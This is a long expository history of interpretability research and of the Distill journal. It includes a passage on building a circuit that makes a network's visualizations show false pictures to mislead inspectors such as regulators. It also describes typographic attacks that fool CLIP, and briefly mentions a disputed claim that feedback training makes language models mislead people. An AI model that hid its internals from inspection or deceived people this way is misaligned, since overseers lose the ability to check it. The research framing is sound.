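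The next module, 4d, no longer has a clean car detector and instead spreads information about cars over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Module 4d has 528 channels, so at most 528 directions in its activation space can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be almost at right angles. Features stored along these directions interfere only a little, so later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

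Superposition makes circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. The car example couldn't show how common superposition is, but *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tested the idea more broadly. It used image models instead of human judgement to score how interpretable a unit is, and found combinations of neurons that scored higher than single neurons. Superposition predicts this result, but the result doesn't establish why a network would mix cars with dogs.

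### The circuits articles

A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. *Zoom In* makes three claims about circuits, all of which it calls speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, often to single neurons, and people can understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
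3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

The best evidence for the first claim concerns curve detectors. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Three use the kinds of picture found in Microscope: optimized images, photographs and artificial curves. For the fourth, they rotated photographs and saw one detector's response fade as the response of the detector for the next angle grew. The other three depend on the network's weights. The weights show how the network detects curves, later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected, and setting weights by hand produces similar detectors.

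Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated 3b:379. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves, while weak ones were harder to interpret. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for about 55% of the neuron's total activation. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed when labelling.

For the second claim, the essay describes how InceptionV1 recognizes dog heads. Some neurons respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other over several layers. Later neurons combine the two groups and respond to heads facing either way. In 2025, Bozoukov used sparse autoencoders to find a related pattern, in which features for animals facing left and right in module 4b both fed a feature for animal faces in 4c. Circuits can also be tested more directly than most interpretations,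 because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

The third claim had the weakest support, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. The essay shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, with links to Microscope for comparison. Schubert and colleagues later found high-low frequency detectors in three other networks, between 29% and 33% of the way through each. These networks had mostly been trained on the same ImageNet photographs, which might explain some of the similarity. The researchers found only a few candidates in the AlexNet trained on places.

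The third claim also affects how long a catalogue stays useful. If it is largely true, researchers could compile what the essay calls a "periodic table of visual features", and what they learned from InceptionV1 would help them understand newer networks. If it is largely false, they would have to start again with each new network.

The next article in the series sorted all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. The families were provisional, and while some neurons would get whole articles, others had received only a few minutes' attention. Clicking on a neuron's picture showed its strongest connections to the layers before and after it. The article also used the pictures as names, because hundreds of unit numbers are hard to remember. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares understanding a network to reading a program whose variables have lost their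 meanings, and having to work out that one stands for "wheel" and another for "car".

The same six people wrote *Zoom In* and made Microscope, so the catalogue's best-documented use was by its own makers. They invited others to join them on Distill's Slack chat, and in the essay they thank several outsiders for detailed feedback on Slack.

### CLIP and multimodal neurons

OpenAI had planned to add more models and techniques within months. In March 2021, eleven months after the launch, it added every neuron of one version of CLIP, a vision network that learns from images and text together. CLIP's pages showed optimized images, dataset examples, and text that matched each neuron.

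The new pages accompanied *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a Distill article about CLIP neurons that respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. OpenAI compared it to the "Halle Berry" neuron, which neuroscientists had found in a human patient in 2005. That neuron responded to photographs and drawings of the actress and to her written name.

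Many neurons in CLIP respond to several distinct things, and some concepts have no neuron of their own, so Fortune (2021) oversimplified when it described single neurons as each standing for one idea. CLIP could often recognize that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that a combination of neurons stored this information, which a catalogue organized by neuron could easily miss.

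The findings also helped the researchers fool CLIP. Neuron 1330 responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", so they predicted that adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog would make CLIP label it a piggy bank, and it did. The baseball that changed a model's label from grey whale to great white shark was a similar case of predicting a mistake from an interpretation. Handwritten words could also change CLIP's label, so an attacker needs only pen and paper.

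Other neurons revealed offensive associations. One for the Middle East was associated with terrorism, and another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI published these findings while it was still deciding whether to release larger versions of CLIP.

### A server, a domain and an owner

Anyone can copy Lucid's code and run it for as long as they can find a compatible version of TensorFlow. Microscope was easier to use because visitors didn't have to install anything, but it worked only as long as OpenAI ran a server, kept the web address pointing to it and paid for both. If OpenAI stopped doing any of these, the links to Microscope in every article would break at once, even if the articles stayed online. A reader checking the claims in *Zoom In* relied on Distill to host the text, OpenAI to host the neurons and Google to host the weights.

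Microscope needed maintenance even though its pictures were already finished. The credits in Goh and colleagues' paper mention the "difficult technical challenges" of moving it to a different backend, the software that runs behind a website. Petrov helped Goh with the move, in addition to their work on adding CLIP to the catalogue.

The images had a Creative Commons licence, so other people could republish them. Someone has built a separate catalogue of InceptionV1 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0* have space for an optimized image and the ten photographs that most activate the neuron, each with a crop of the relevant part. Links in old articles stay broken because a copy or rebuilt catalogue has new addresses. But a broken Microscope link still contains the network, layer and unit number, which a reader with the same version of the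 network can use to regenerate the image.

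## Testing whether the pictures and heat maps can be trusted, 2018–2026

People who use Lucid, Microscope or Captum mostly judge the results by eye, but a result can look right for reasons that have little to do with the network. This could be true of a picture full of floppy ears that seems to describe an ear detector, or a heat map that covers the dog and seems to explain the label "dog". Researchers began testing for this problem in 2018.

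### Heat maps from a scrambled network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network's weights are erased. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output down to the input. After each replacement, they redrew the heat maps and compared them with the originals.

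Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, even with every weight randomized. This method computes the gradient but sets negative entries to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives crisp, attractive outlines. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces strikingly similar images.

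With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were given random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions disappeared almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline survives because pixels that match the baseline get zero attribution, whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, even random gradients produce a map in the shape of the digit. A user who displays the size of each attribution without its sign therefore discards the part that depended on the weights.

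In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Their integrated-gradients maps still showed recognizable digits, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the maps for real explanations.

A method that fails these tests can't help anyone debug a network. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map of pure noise that changed with the weights would pass too. Failures are also open to question, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. It passed, as did the plain gradient. It may have failed earlier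 partly because many photographs have one main object, which almost any map will outline. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to the heat maps of a new classifier and found that they changed a great deal.

### A theorem about attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied whether attributions can answer practical questions, such as whether the attribution for "credit score" can tell a rejected loan applicant if a higher score would help.

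A model with a single input shows the difficulty. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the example is 2. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(2) − f(0). Now compare two models:

A(x) = x/2

B(x) = 2x up to x = 1, and 3 − x after that

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example, so the input gets an attribution of 1 in each. But raising the input slightly from 2 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The plain gradient at 2 distinguishes the two models, since it is 0.5 for A and −1 for B.

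The theorem generalizes this. A user wants to decide between two ways a model might behave near an example, such as "rising" and "falling", and has any rule at all for deciding from the attribution. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly answers "rising", for the rising model on which it does worst. Sensitivity is the same for "falling". Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. Always answering "falling" gives 0 and 1. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination than these. The result holds under the following conditions:

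- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used form of Shapley values, meet both requirements.
- The input can vary continuously around the example, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range the user is asking about.
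- The possible models include functions that behave in the chosen way near the example and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough for this.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, for a user who knows only the attribution and the general type of model. Attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. For 20 examples per dataset, they changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range. They checked whether the attributions had predicted the direction of the effect, and whether the input mattered much.

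Integrated gradients and SHAP stayed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better, but on images every method was close to guessing. People who use these methods on images rarely ask about a single pixel. They usually want to know what would happen if a bright region were hidden, which the image experiments did not test.

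The paper's remedy is to run the model on changed inputs and see how the output changes. For ten pixels, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of real effects with no false alarms. Captum's occlusion and ablation methods are rougher versions of the same approach. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attribution to individual inputs fails even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and argues for scoring groups of inputs instead.

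Heat maps also had modest results in tests with people. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that attribution methods helped users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Fel considers the possibility that heat maps show where a network finds its evidence but not what it finds there. Feature visualization is supposed to show what it finds.

### Predicting a neuron's response

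In 2020 Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues in Tübingen measured whether optimized pictures help people understand inner neurons, which no earlier study they knew of had done. For their paper, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, they showed volunteers nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In some trials the examples were pictures made with the 2017 method behind Lucid, and in others they were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

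Volunteers answered correctly 92% of the time with the photographs and 82% with the synthetic images. They were also about four seconds faster with the photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did restricting the test to channels picked for being easy to interpret.

The optimized pictures clearly carried information, since guessing would give 50%. The task also favors photographs in one respect, because it doesn't penalize a mistake that optimized pictures are meant to prevent. A volunteer who mistakes a grass detector for a dog detector, because its top photographs all contain dogs, will still choose the right photograph if it contains a dog too, as it probably does.

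In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether optimized pictures help people understand what activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square hiding a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. People had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If optimized pictures isolate what a unit responds to, they should help people choose correctly more than photographs do.

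| Task | With optimized pictures | With photographs | With no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the activating photograph, nine examples of each kind | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| The same, with one activating example | 65% | 73% | Not reported for this version |
| Choose the less damaging square | About 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The study used 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. A person who always chose the copy with the main object still visible would have scored 63% without any examples. The pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did. This is direct evidence against the claimed advantage of optimization, although the test may not be sensitive enough to detect a small one. A fixed square often covers the relevant feature badly, and even the researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers.

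Both studies used InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to understand, as they might be if having more neurons reduces the need for one neuron to serve several purposes. It compared nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Of more than 130,000 responses collected, about 76,000 passed quality checks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs appeared slightly harder. Photographs again helped more than optimized pictures for every network.

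They then made the original task slightly harder for two of the networks. People had to compare photographs from just inside the extremes of activation, rather than the most and least activating photographs in ImageNet. Their accuracy with optimized pictures fell almost to chance. I find this the most damaging of the human results, because most of a unit's activations are less extreme.

The results may understate how useful the pictures can be, because earlier researchers had tuned the method's settings for InceptionV1, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel could readjust only the most important ones for each network.

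### A network built to show false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that someone who controls a network can make its feature visualizations show anything. Their method uses a small classifier to tell whether the network is processing a photograph or a visualization under construction. This works because feature visualization starts from noise and never passes through anything resembling a photograph.

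Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. Let E be the classifier's output, 1 for a photograph and 0 for an artificial picture, and let k be a very large number. Three more units complete the circuit:

B = ReLU(D − k × E)

C = ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so the large subtraction sets B to 0 and A equals F. For an artificial picture, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in any photograph, but drawing it with Lucid's method produces a picture of a donut.

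Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, so that the picture for each category was that of a different category. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, the pictures showed the Mona Lisa. They also manipulated the pictures for a different network without using a classifier, by adding units that output nothing unless the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical pictures, with no loss of accuracy.

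This matters more to a regulator who wants to inspect a company's model using such pictures than to a researcher studying a network that nobody has tampered with, so the team also tested the ordinary InceptionV1. They generated a picture for each category and compared the activations it produced, layer by layer, with those of photographs from that category. Through the first two thirds of the network, the picture's activations were about as similar to those of the category's photographs as the activations of photographs from unrelated categories were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

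The network thus classifies the pictures correctly, but largely through different internal processing from what it uses for photographs. The test covered only output units, whose correct meanings are known, while researchers used Lucid and Microscope mainly to study inner channels.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

The paper also includes a theorem showing that even perfect visualizations can't guarantee a smaller maximum error in predicting a unit's activations than always guessing the midpoint of their range. Here a unit is a function that assigns an activation to every possible image, and a perfect visualization supplies the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with both values. For any way of predicting other activations from this information, some function of the same type with the same extremes makes the prediction wrong somewhere by at least half the range,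 and guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than that.

One unit might stay near 0 for almost every image and rise to 1 only close to its ideal picture, while another stays near 1 for almost every image. Both could still have the same two extreme images. The theorem covers neural networks in general, including those trained in the standard way, and even functions that only rise as their inputs rise. A related result shows that the pictures can't guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Guarantees are possible for a few very restricted types of function, such as a straight line with one input.

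As with the attribution theorem, this is a statement about guarantees. It assumes a user who has the two extreme images and nothing else.

### Pictures as hypotheses

Olah and his co-authors had never recommended using the pictures that way. *Feature Visualization* warned that the method alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. The circuits researchers used pictures to form hypotheses about what a neuron does, then tested them by other means, as they did with their seven arguments about curve detectors.

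This answers the objection from the theorem, because a researcher with weights and photographs has far more information than the theorem allows. It also fits the advice of Geirhos and colleagues to use the pictures for exploration, not confirmation. The human experiments are harder to answer, because if the later checks provide most of the evidence, the picture only has to supply a good first guess, and photographs seem to do that at least as well with less computation. Pictures still have an advantage for finding things nobody expected, such as high-low frequency detectors, but none of these experiments measured discovery.

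The checks also take a lot of work. Making seven arguments for one family of neurons is reasonable in a research article, but nobody could do the same for all of the roughly seven thousand units in InceptionV1.

### MACO and newer networks

Some of the disappointing results might be the fault of the 2017 method rather than of optimized pictures in general. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* proposed MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave and optimizes only the phase:

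image = inverse Fourier transform of r × e^(iφ)

Here r is the list of strengths, each fixed at its average in ImageNet photographs, and φ is the list of phases. Fixing r halves the number of values to optimize and removes the need for most of Lucid's random transformations, leaving only random crops and added noise.

The researchers used each method to generate pictures of 500 ImageNet categories, then tested six other classifiers on them. When the pictures came from a vision transformer, the classifiers recognized 48% to 84% of those made with MACO and 25% to 62% of those made with the older method. The gap was much wider for a deep convolutional network, where they recognized 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures and 20% to 64% of the others.

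In a version of the hidden-square experiment with 174 participants, the older pictures were not significantly better than no pictures. With MACO, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 to 1.9 times those with the older pictures, depending on how the pictures were displayed. This is good evidence that the older method of making pictures was part of the problem. The experiment used only output categories, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", and had no condition with photographs, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that photographs work better. MACO could also leave out a fine pattern that a network relies on if that pattern is rare in photographs, because it fixes the strengths at natural values.

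### Descriptions in words

By 2026, vision researchers could also have a program describe a neuron in words. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, combine a language model with an image generator in a loop:

1. The language model receives a scoreboard of descriptions already tried, with the neuron's average activation for each, and proposes a new one.
2. The image generator makes five images of it.
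3. The network under study processes the images, and the program records how strongly the neuron responds.
4. The program adds the description and its score to the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader summary of the best three descriptions, and LINE returns the highest-scoring description. For one neuron, the search began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting".

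A benchmark called CoSy tests text descriptions of neurons by generating images from each description and comparing the neuron's responses to them with its responses to control images. A score of 0.5 means the description is no better than chance, and 1 means every generated image activates the neuron more than every control image. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are earlier methods that choose descriptions from a fixed vocabulary.

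| Network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DINOv3, a vision transformer | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average over all six networks tested | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

For about a quarter of neurons, the language model had generated the winning description, which a fixed vocabulary would have missed. The researchers also edited photographs to remove the object a description named. Removing a steam train or a volcano reduced the relevant neuron's activation almost to zero, but other edits failed or left artefacts that made the result hard to interpret.

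The high scores are partly due to LINE and the benchmark using the same image generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore ran another test without generated images, which measured how well a description predicts a neuron's activation across a whole dataset. LINE still did best overall, but the average correlation was only about 0.05, where 1 would be perfect. LINE searches for the words that produce the highest activation, so its descriptions, like optimized pictures, reveal little about the rest of a neuron's behaviour. It can also settle on one meaning of a polysemantic neuron and miss the others.

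Researchers still use optimized pictures. *SALVE* (2025) draws the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network, using random transformations much like Lucid's. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes another way to keep pictures natural, because hand-made constraints may introduce biases. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead shows the small patches of photographs that most activate each feature, because a feature in an early layer may respond to a single patch, and the whole photograph would then reveal little.

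Neuroscientists use the method too. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) optimized images to activate chosen parts of the human visual cortex. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain responses, and obtained face-like pictures for a region known to respond to faces. The picture with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so the paper recommends making several and choosing by inspection. This again relies on judgement by eye, which the experiments were meant to replace.

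### Doubts and dates

The criticism of feature visualization came too late to explain why work on Lucid slowed. The last main article built on Lucid, about activation atlases, appeared in March 2019, and by April 2020 Carter and Olah were working at OpenAI. Borowski and colleagues published their experiment in October 2020. OpenAI added CLIP to Microscope five months later, and the theorem and MACO followed only in 2023. Researchers had voiced doubts earlier, including a worry in 2015 that published pictures were hand-picked, but these didn't prevent Lucid's development.

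For attribution, the criticism came first. Adebayo and colleagues published their test a year before Facebook released Captum, and new versions of Captum are still being released despite the later theorem. Its developers also responded to criticism by adding measures of whether an attribution is accurate and stable in version 0.3. Some of the critics also made tools. Been Kim, who led the work on concept activation vectors, co-authored the scrambling test and both theorems.

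Doubts about the pictures could still have discouraged people from reviving Lucid after 2021. None of these papers contains direct evidence of that, and the continuing work on optimized pictures suggests that researchers still wanted the method. By 2025, though, they often wanted to visualize sparse-autoencoder features or parts of vision transformers, while Lucid's defaults and ready-made pictures were designed for the neurons of InceptionV1. Lucid probably lost more users because its method failed on deeper networks than because of the experiments with volunteers.

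## Why Distill stopped in 2021 and where interactive articles went

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus and warned that it might last indefinitely. They no longer believed the theory they had built the journal on, and running it had worn them out. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the statement for the editorial team. Articles already under review could still be published, and authors could keep adding to the threads.

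### The theory the editors gave up

Carter and Olah started Distill because they believed that researchers avoided interactive articles when universities gave no credit for them, and that a journal would change this. By 2021 the editors thought that open-minded institutions valued a good article wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even if a journal had published it. They had also come to see the amount of work, and the shortage of people who could do both the science and the design, as bigger obstacles than the lack of somewhere to publish.

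The editors gave no figures on hiring or promotion, so their claim about institutions rests on their impressions. The journal's high citation average doesn't show whether they were right, because researchers will cite a useful article whether or not a promotion committee counts it. The editors had better grounds for their claim about effort, because they had watched authors spend over 100 hours on an article and still need help.

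The editors still thought Distill had done a lot of good, which they credited to mentoring authors, providing the template, publishing excellent articles by people involved in the journal, and giving authors encouragement and a community. None of these requires a journal, and the editors had come to think that running Distill as one hindered this work.

### Coaching authors and judging them

Coaching works best when it starts early in a project and when mentors choose people with similar interests and take on only as many as they have time for, but a journal's editors have to deal with whoever submits. Distill's editors often saw an article only after its foundations were fixed, too late for their best advice. An editor who had coached an author also had to judge the article.

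Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship. That would have been a fair reward for tens of hours of work, but a co-author can't judge the article independently. Having a colleague judge it instead solved only part of the problem, because critics already thought too many articles had editors among their authors.

The editors' own articles caused a similar problem. Anything they published in Distill could look like self-promotion, even if someone at arm's length had approved it, so they held back several pieces that they believed readers would have valued. Nobody would have objected to those pieces on a personal website, where people expect to find the owner's work. The editors concluded that a structure that makes a public good look corrupt is probably flawed.

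### Burnout

For early articles, volunteer editors often spent 50 hours or more improving someone else's draft, about as much work as writing a short article. They did this on top of full-time jobs, and readers never saw the work. The editors had also never settled how much help they owed an author. If they did too little, they fell short of the journal's standards, but doing more took time from their research and made them more invested in an article that a colleague might have to reject. The statement describes "a constant sense that we were falling short".

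Several volunteers burned out, and the editors blamed this at least partly on the journal's design. They named conflicting goals and unachievable goals as two of the biggest risk factors for burnout. Burnout also slowed reviews and made them more like those of an ordinary journal, and the editors were no longer sure that the process was worth authors' time.

These problems were at least three years old. In August 2018, Distill described its editors as "severely over-capacity" and stuck in "paralyzing dual roles" as mentors and judges. It introduced new review rules that year to relieve them, but in 2021 every article still took significant work. This failure is fairly good evidence that volunteers couldn't run this kind of journal at this standard, even with better rules.

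### Why they didn't hand it over

The editors considered finding successors but decided against it. They wrote that much of Distill's value lay in illustrating "a weird and idiosyncratic vision", and they felt protective of it. They preferred to preserve the journal as it was rather than let the editing get worse. In 2018 they had already wanted new editors to be deeply aligned with the journal's unusual values.

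In the same statement, the editors also feared that Distill took up institutional space and discouraged people who might do the job better. An indefinite hiatus leaves some of that problem in place, because a would-be founder can't tell whether Distill will return. Anyone could still start a similar journal under another name, since the template was open source and the editors encouraged others to use it, but a new journal would have had to build its own reputation and readership.

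### Would paid editors have been enough?

One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* called Distill's troubles "entirely fixable by money". The commenter argued that the journal was wasting senior researchers' time on work that it could have hired designers, web programmers and less experienced machine-learning staff to do.

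Another commenter thought this underestimated the work of managing such people. For at least the first six months, training a junior team to share an editor's taste would take much more time than doing the work alone. A part-time editor who tried it would soon burn out as well. This commenter thought a journal like Distill needed at least two full-time editors with a shared vision, but later said that the objection had been too negative and that a funded second attempt would still be exciting.

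Paying for the hours would not have cost much. Distill published 13 papers in 2020, and helping authors for 50 to 80 hours per paper would have taken 650 to 1,040 hours, or between a third and a little over half of one person's working year. The true figure was probably lower, because the editors had cut back on coaching and several of the papers were short thread articles. Handling rejected submissions and running the journal would have added to the work. Two full-time editors could probably have done all this, if the journal could have found people with the right skills who wanted the job.

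Money would have helped with some of the editors' complaints more than others:

| Problem | Likely effect of two paid editors |
|---|---|
| Dozens of hours of help per article | Largely solved, since this would be their job |
| The same person coaches and decides | Eased, since one could coach and the other decide |
| Editors publish in their own journal | Unchanged, unless the editors stopped writing for it |
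| Advice comes too late | Eased, if they had time to work with authors before submission |
| Universities ignore the journal's name | Unchanged |

Nobody tried this, so the evidence doesn't show whether the problem was a flawed structure or a lack of money. The statement doesn't discuss salaries. Donors had been willing to put $125,000 into the Distill prize, which suggests some money for editing might have been available, though the prize was a separate legal entity.

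The two explanations also overlap. Paid staff would have been most useful for coaching authors and building diagrams, and neither requires a journal. If the editors were right about universities, a well-funded Distill could have produced more good articles without doing much for their authors' careers. Companies sometimes pay for this kind of work. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, reports that Sam Rose, who makes interactive explanations, joined the software company ngrok as a developer educator in September 2025. Rose's first large piece there explained how language models work, starting with a technique for reusing earlier computation. However, an employer has less reason to pay for explaining other people's research.

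### No mention of a new research topic

The editors did not mention a change in what they studied in their statement, although by the end of 2021 Olah was working on language models at Anthropic. A new subject would have been a poor reason to close Distill, which covered machine learning in general and had published on statistics, optimization and the role of social scientists in AI safety. The overwork also began while Olah and Carter were still studying vision networks, and the editors wrote that they had struggled with the decision for several years.

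Olah's new team at Anthropic would have kept using the journal. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where it publishes its research, the team wrote, "Previously we would have submitted to Distill". New jobs may still have left the editors less time to volunteer, but this isn't mentioned in the statement.

### The journal since 2021

Distill published two more articles, both on 2 September 2021 and both about graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and social networks as points joined by lines. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (2021) examines how to adapt the convolutions of image classifiers to such data. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) opens with a diagram in which readers hover over a point to see how it gathers information from its neighbours. The editors had promised to finish reviewing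 papers already in progress, which probably explains both articles.

In June 2026 Distill still listed these two as its newest articles, and both pages loaded that summer or early autumn. By November 2026, Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* gave the journal's dates as 2016 to 2021, called the hiatus "indefinite" and still advertised the $10,000 prizes. Keeping the articles online takes little work because their diagrams run in the reader's browser. The editors have so far preserved Distill, as they intended, although it has published nothing new in five years.

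### Websites run by AI companies

The editors predicted that most research articles would eventually be self-published. Their example was David Ha, who had worked with collaborators to publish articles such as *World Models* on their own websites using Distill's template. A separate website also gave co-authors from different institutions a neutral place to publish, as Distill had.

Anthropic followed Ha's example. In December 2021 it opened the Transformer Circuits Thread with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which applied the approach of Distill's circuits articles to small language models. It also released PySvelte, a tool for connecting Python to interactive diagrams on web pages. When Anthropic published two long papers on the thread in March 2025, Willison (2025) was delighted that they were web pages with linkable sections and some interactive diagrams instead of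 PDFs.

The thread was still active in 2026. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's news feed, lists six pieces from April to early July. One presents HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Anthropic also posts rough results on the thread, and in *Circuits Updates* (2026) the team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

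The website is less neutral than Distill was. Its original introduction raised the possibility of collaborations with other institutions, but the page's heading is now "Anthropic's Interpretability Research". Researchers elsewhere can copy the format but would need to host their articles and find readers themselves.

OpenAI also published on the web. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations of what neurons respond to, and built a viewer for browsing them. Cammarata, who had helped draft the hiatus statement, had the initial idea for the project and worked on the viewer. OpenAI hosts the paper in its Microsoft storage account, so readers depend on OpenAI to keep it online, as they did with Microscope.

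Self-publication without interactive diagrams has spread much more widely. The news site Transformer reports in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that machine-learning researchers have largely abandoned established journals for preprint servers, which post papers before peer review. Distill's editors were right about where publishing was heading, but most preprints are still PDFs.

### A conference takes blog posts

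The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, tried reviewing and publishing blog posts. Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues proposed this in *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions* on 8 September 2021, two months after Distill's announcement. They thought Distill had stayed a niche journal because it had no link to a big conference, and that a conference's endorsement would earn blog posts wider recognition. Distill's editors had just abandoned a similar theory, which relied on a journal's endorsement instead of a conference's.

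They also objected to self-publication. A blog needs many posts before it has a steady readership, so it mostly benefits researchers who are well established or work for companies with their own writers and designers. A junior researcher with one good post has little chance of being noticed. The success of Anthropic's website doesn't remove this objection, because Anthropic is the kind of company they meant.

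Bubeck and colleagues agreed with Distill's editors that its articles took a lot of effort. They wanted to avoid articles that took "100+ hours", a figure they quoted from Distill's guidelines, and required authors to use Markdown, a simple text format that allows pictures, video and equations. The first call for posts, from ICLR, accepted only posts about papers from earlier ICLR conferences. It also barred authors from writing about work by recent collaborators or colleagues at their own institution, which avoided much of the suspicion that Distill's editors had faced.

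The first edition, in 2022, drew over 60 submissions and accepted 20, according to ICLR (2024). Distill had published only 12 papers by August 2018. The comparison supports the editors' view that effort was the main obstacle, because researchers wrote far more once the format was easy. But ICLR offered the easier format and the conference's name together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Commentary on an existing paper also takes less work than most Distill articles.

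The track accepted 22 posts in 2024, and the 2026 conference had 58 blog post posters and 5,357 accepted papers (ICLR, 2026). These figures show that researchers want to take part, but not whether universities give credit for the posts, which is the point on which Bubeck and colleagues disagreed with Distill.

ICLR has loosened its rules over time. For 2026, it also invited posts about failed ideas and the effects of AI on society, and accepted HTML as well as Markdown, but it still discouraged articles on the scale of Distill's. One post that ICLR (2026) published resembles Distill's 2019 discussion of adversarial examples. In it, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined a paper which had argued that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead people. They attributed much of the result to bugs, corrected one of the experiments and found no support for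 the claim.

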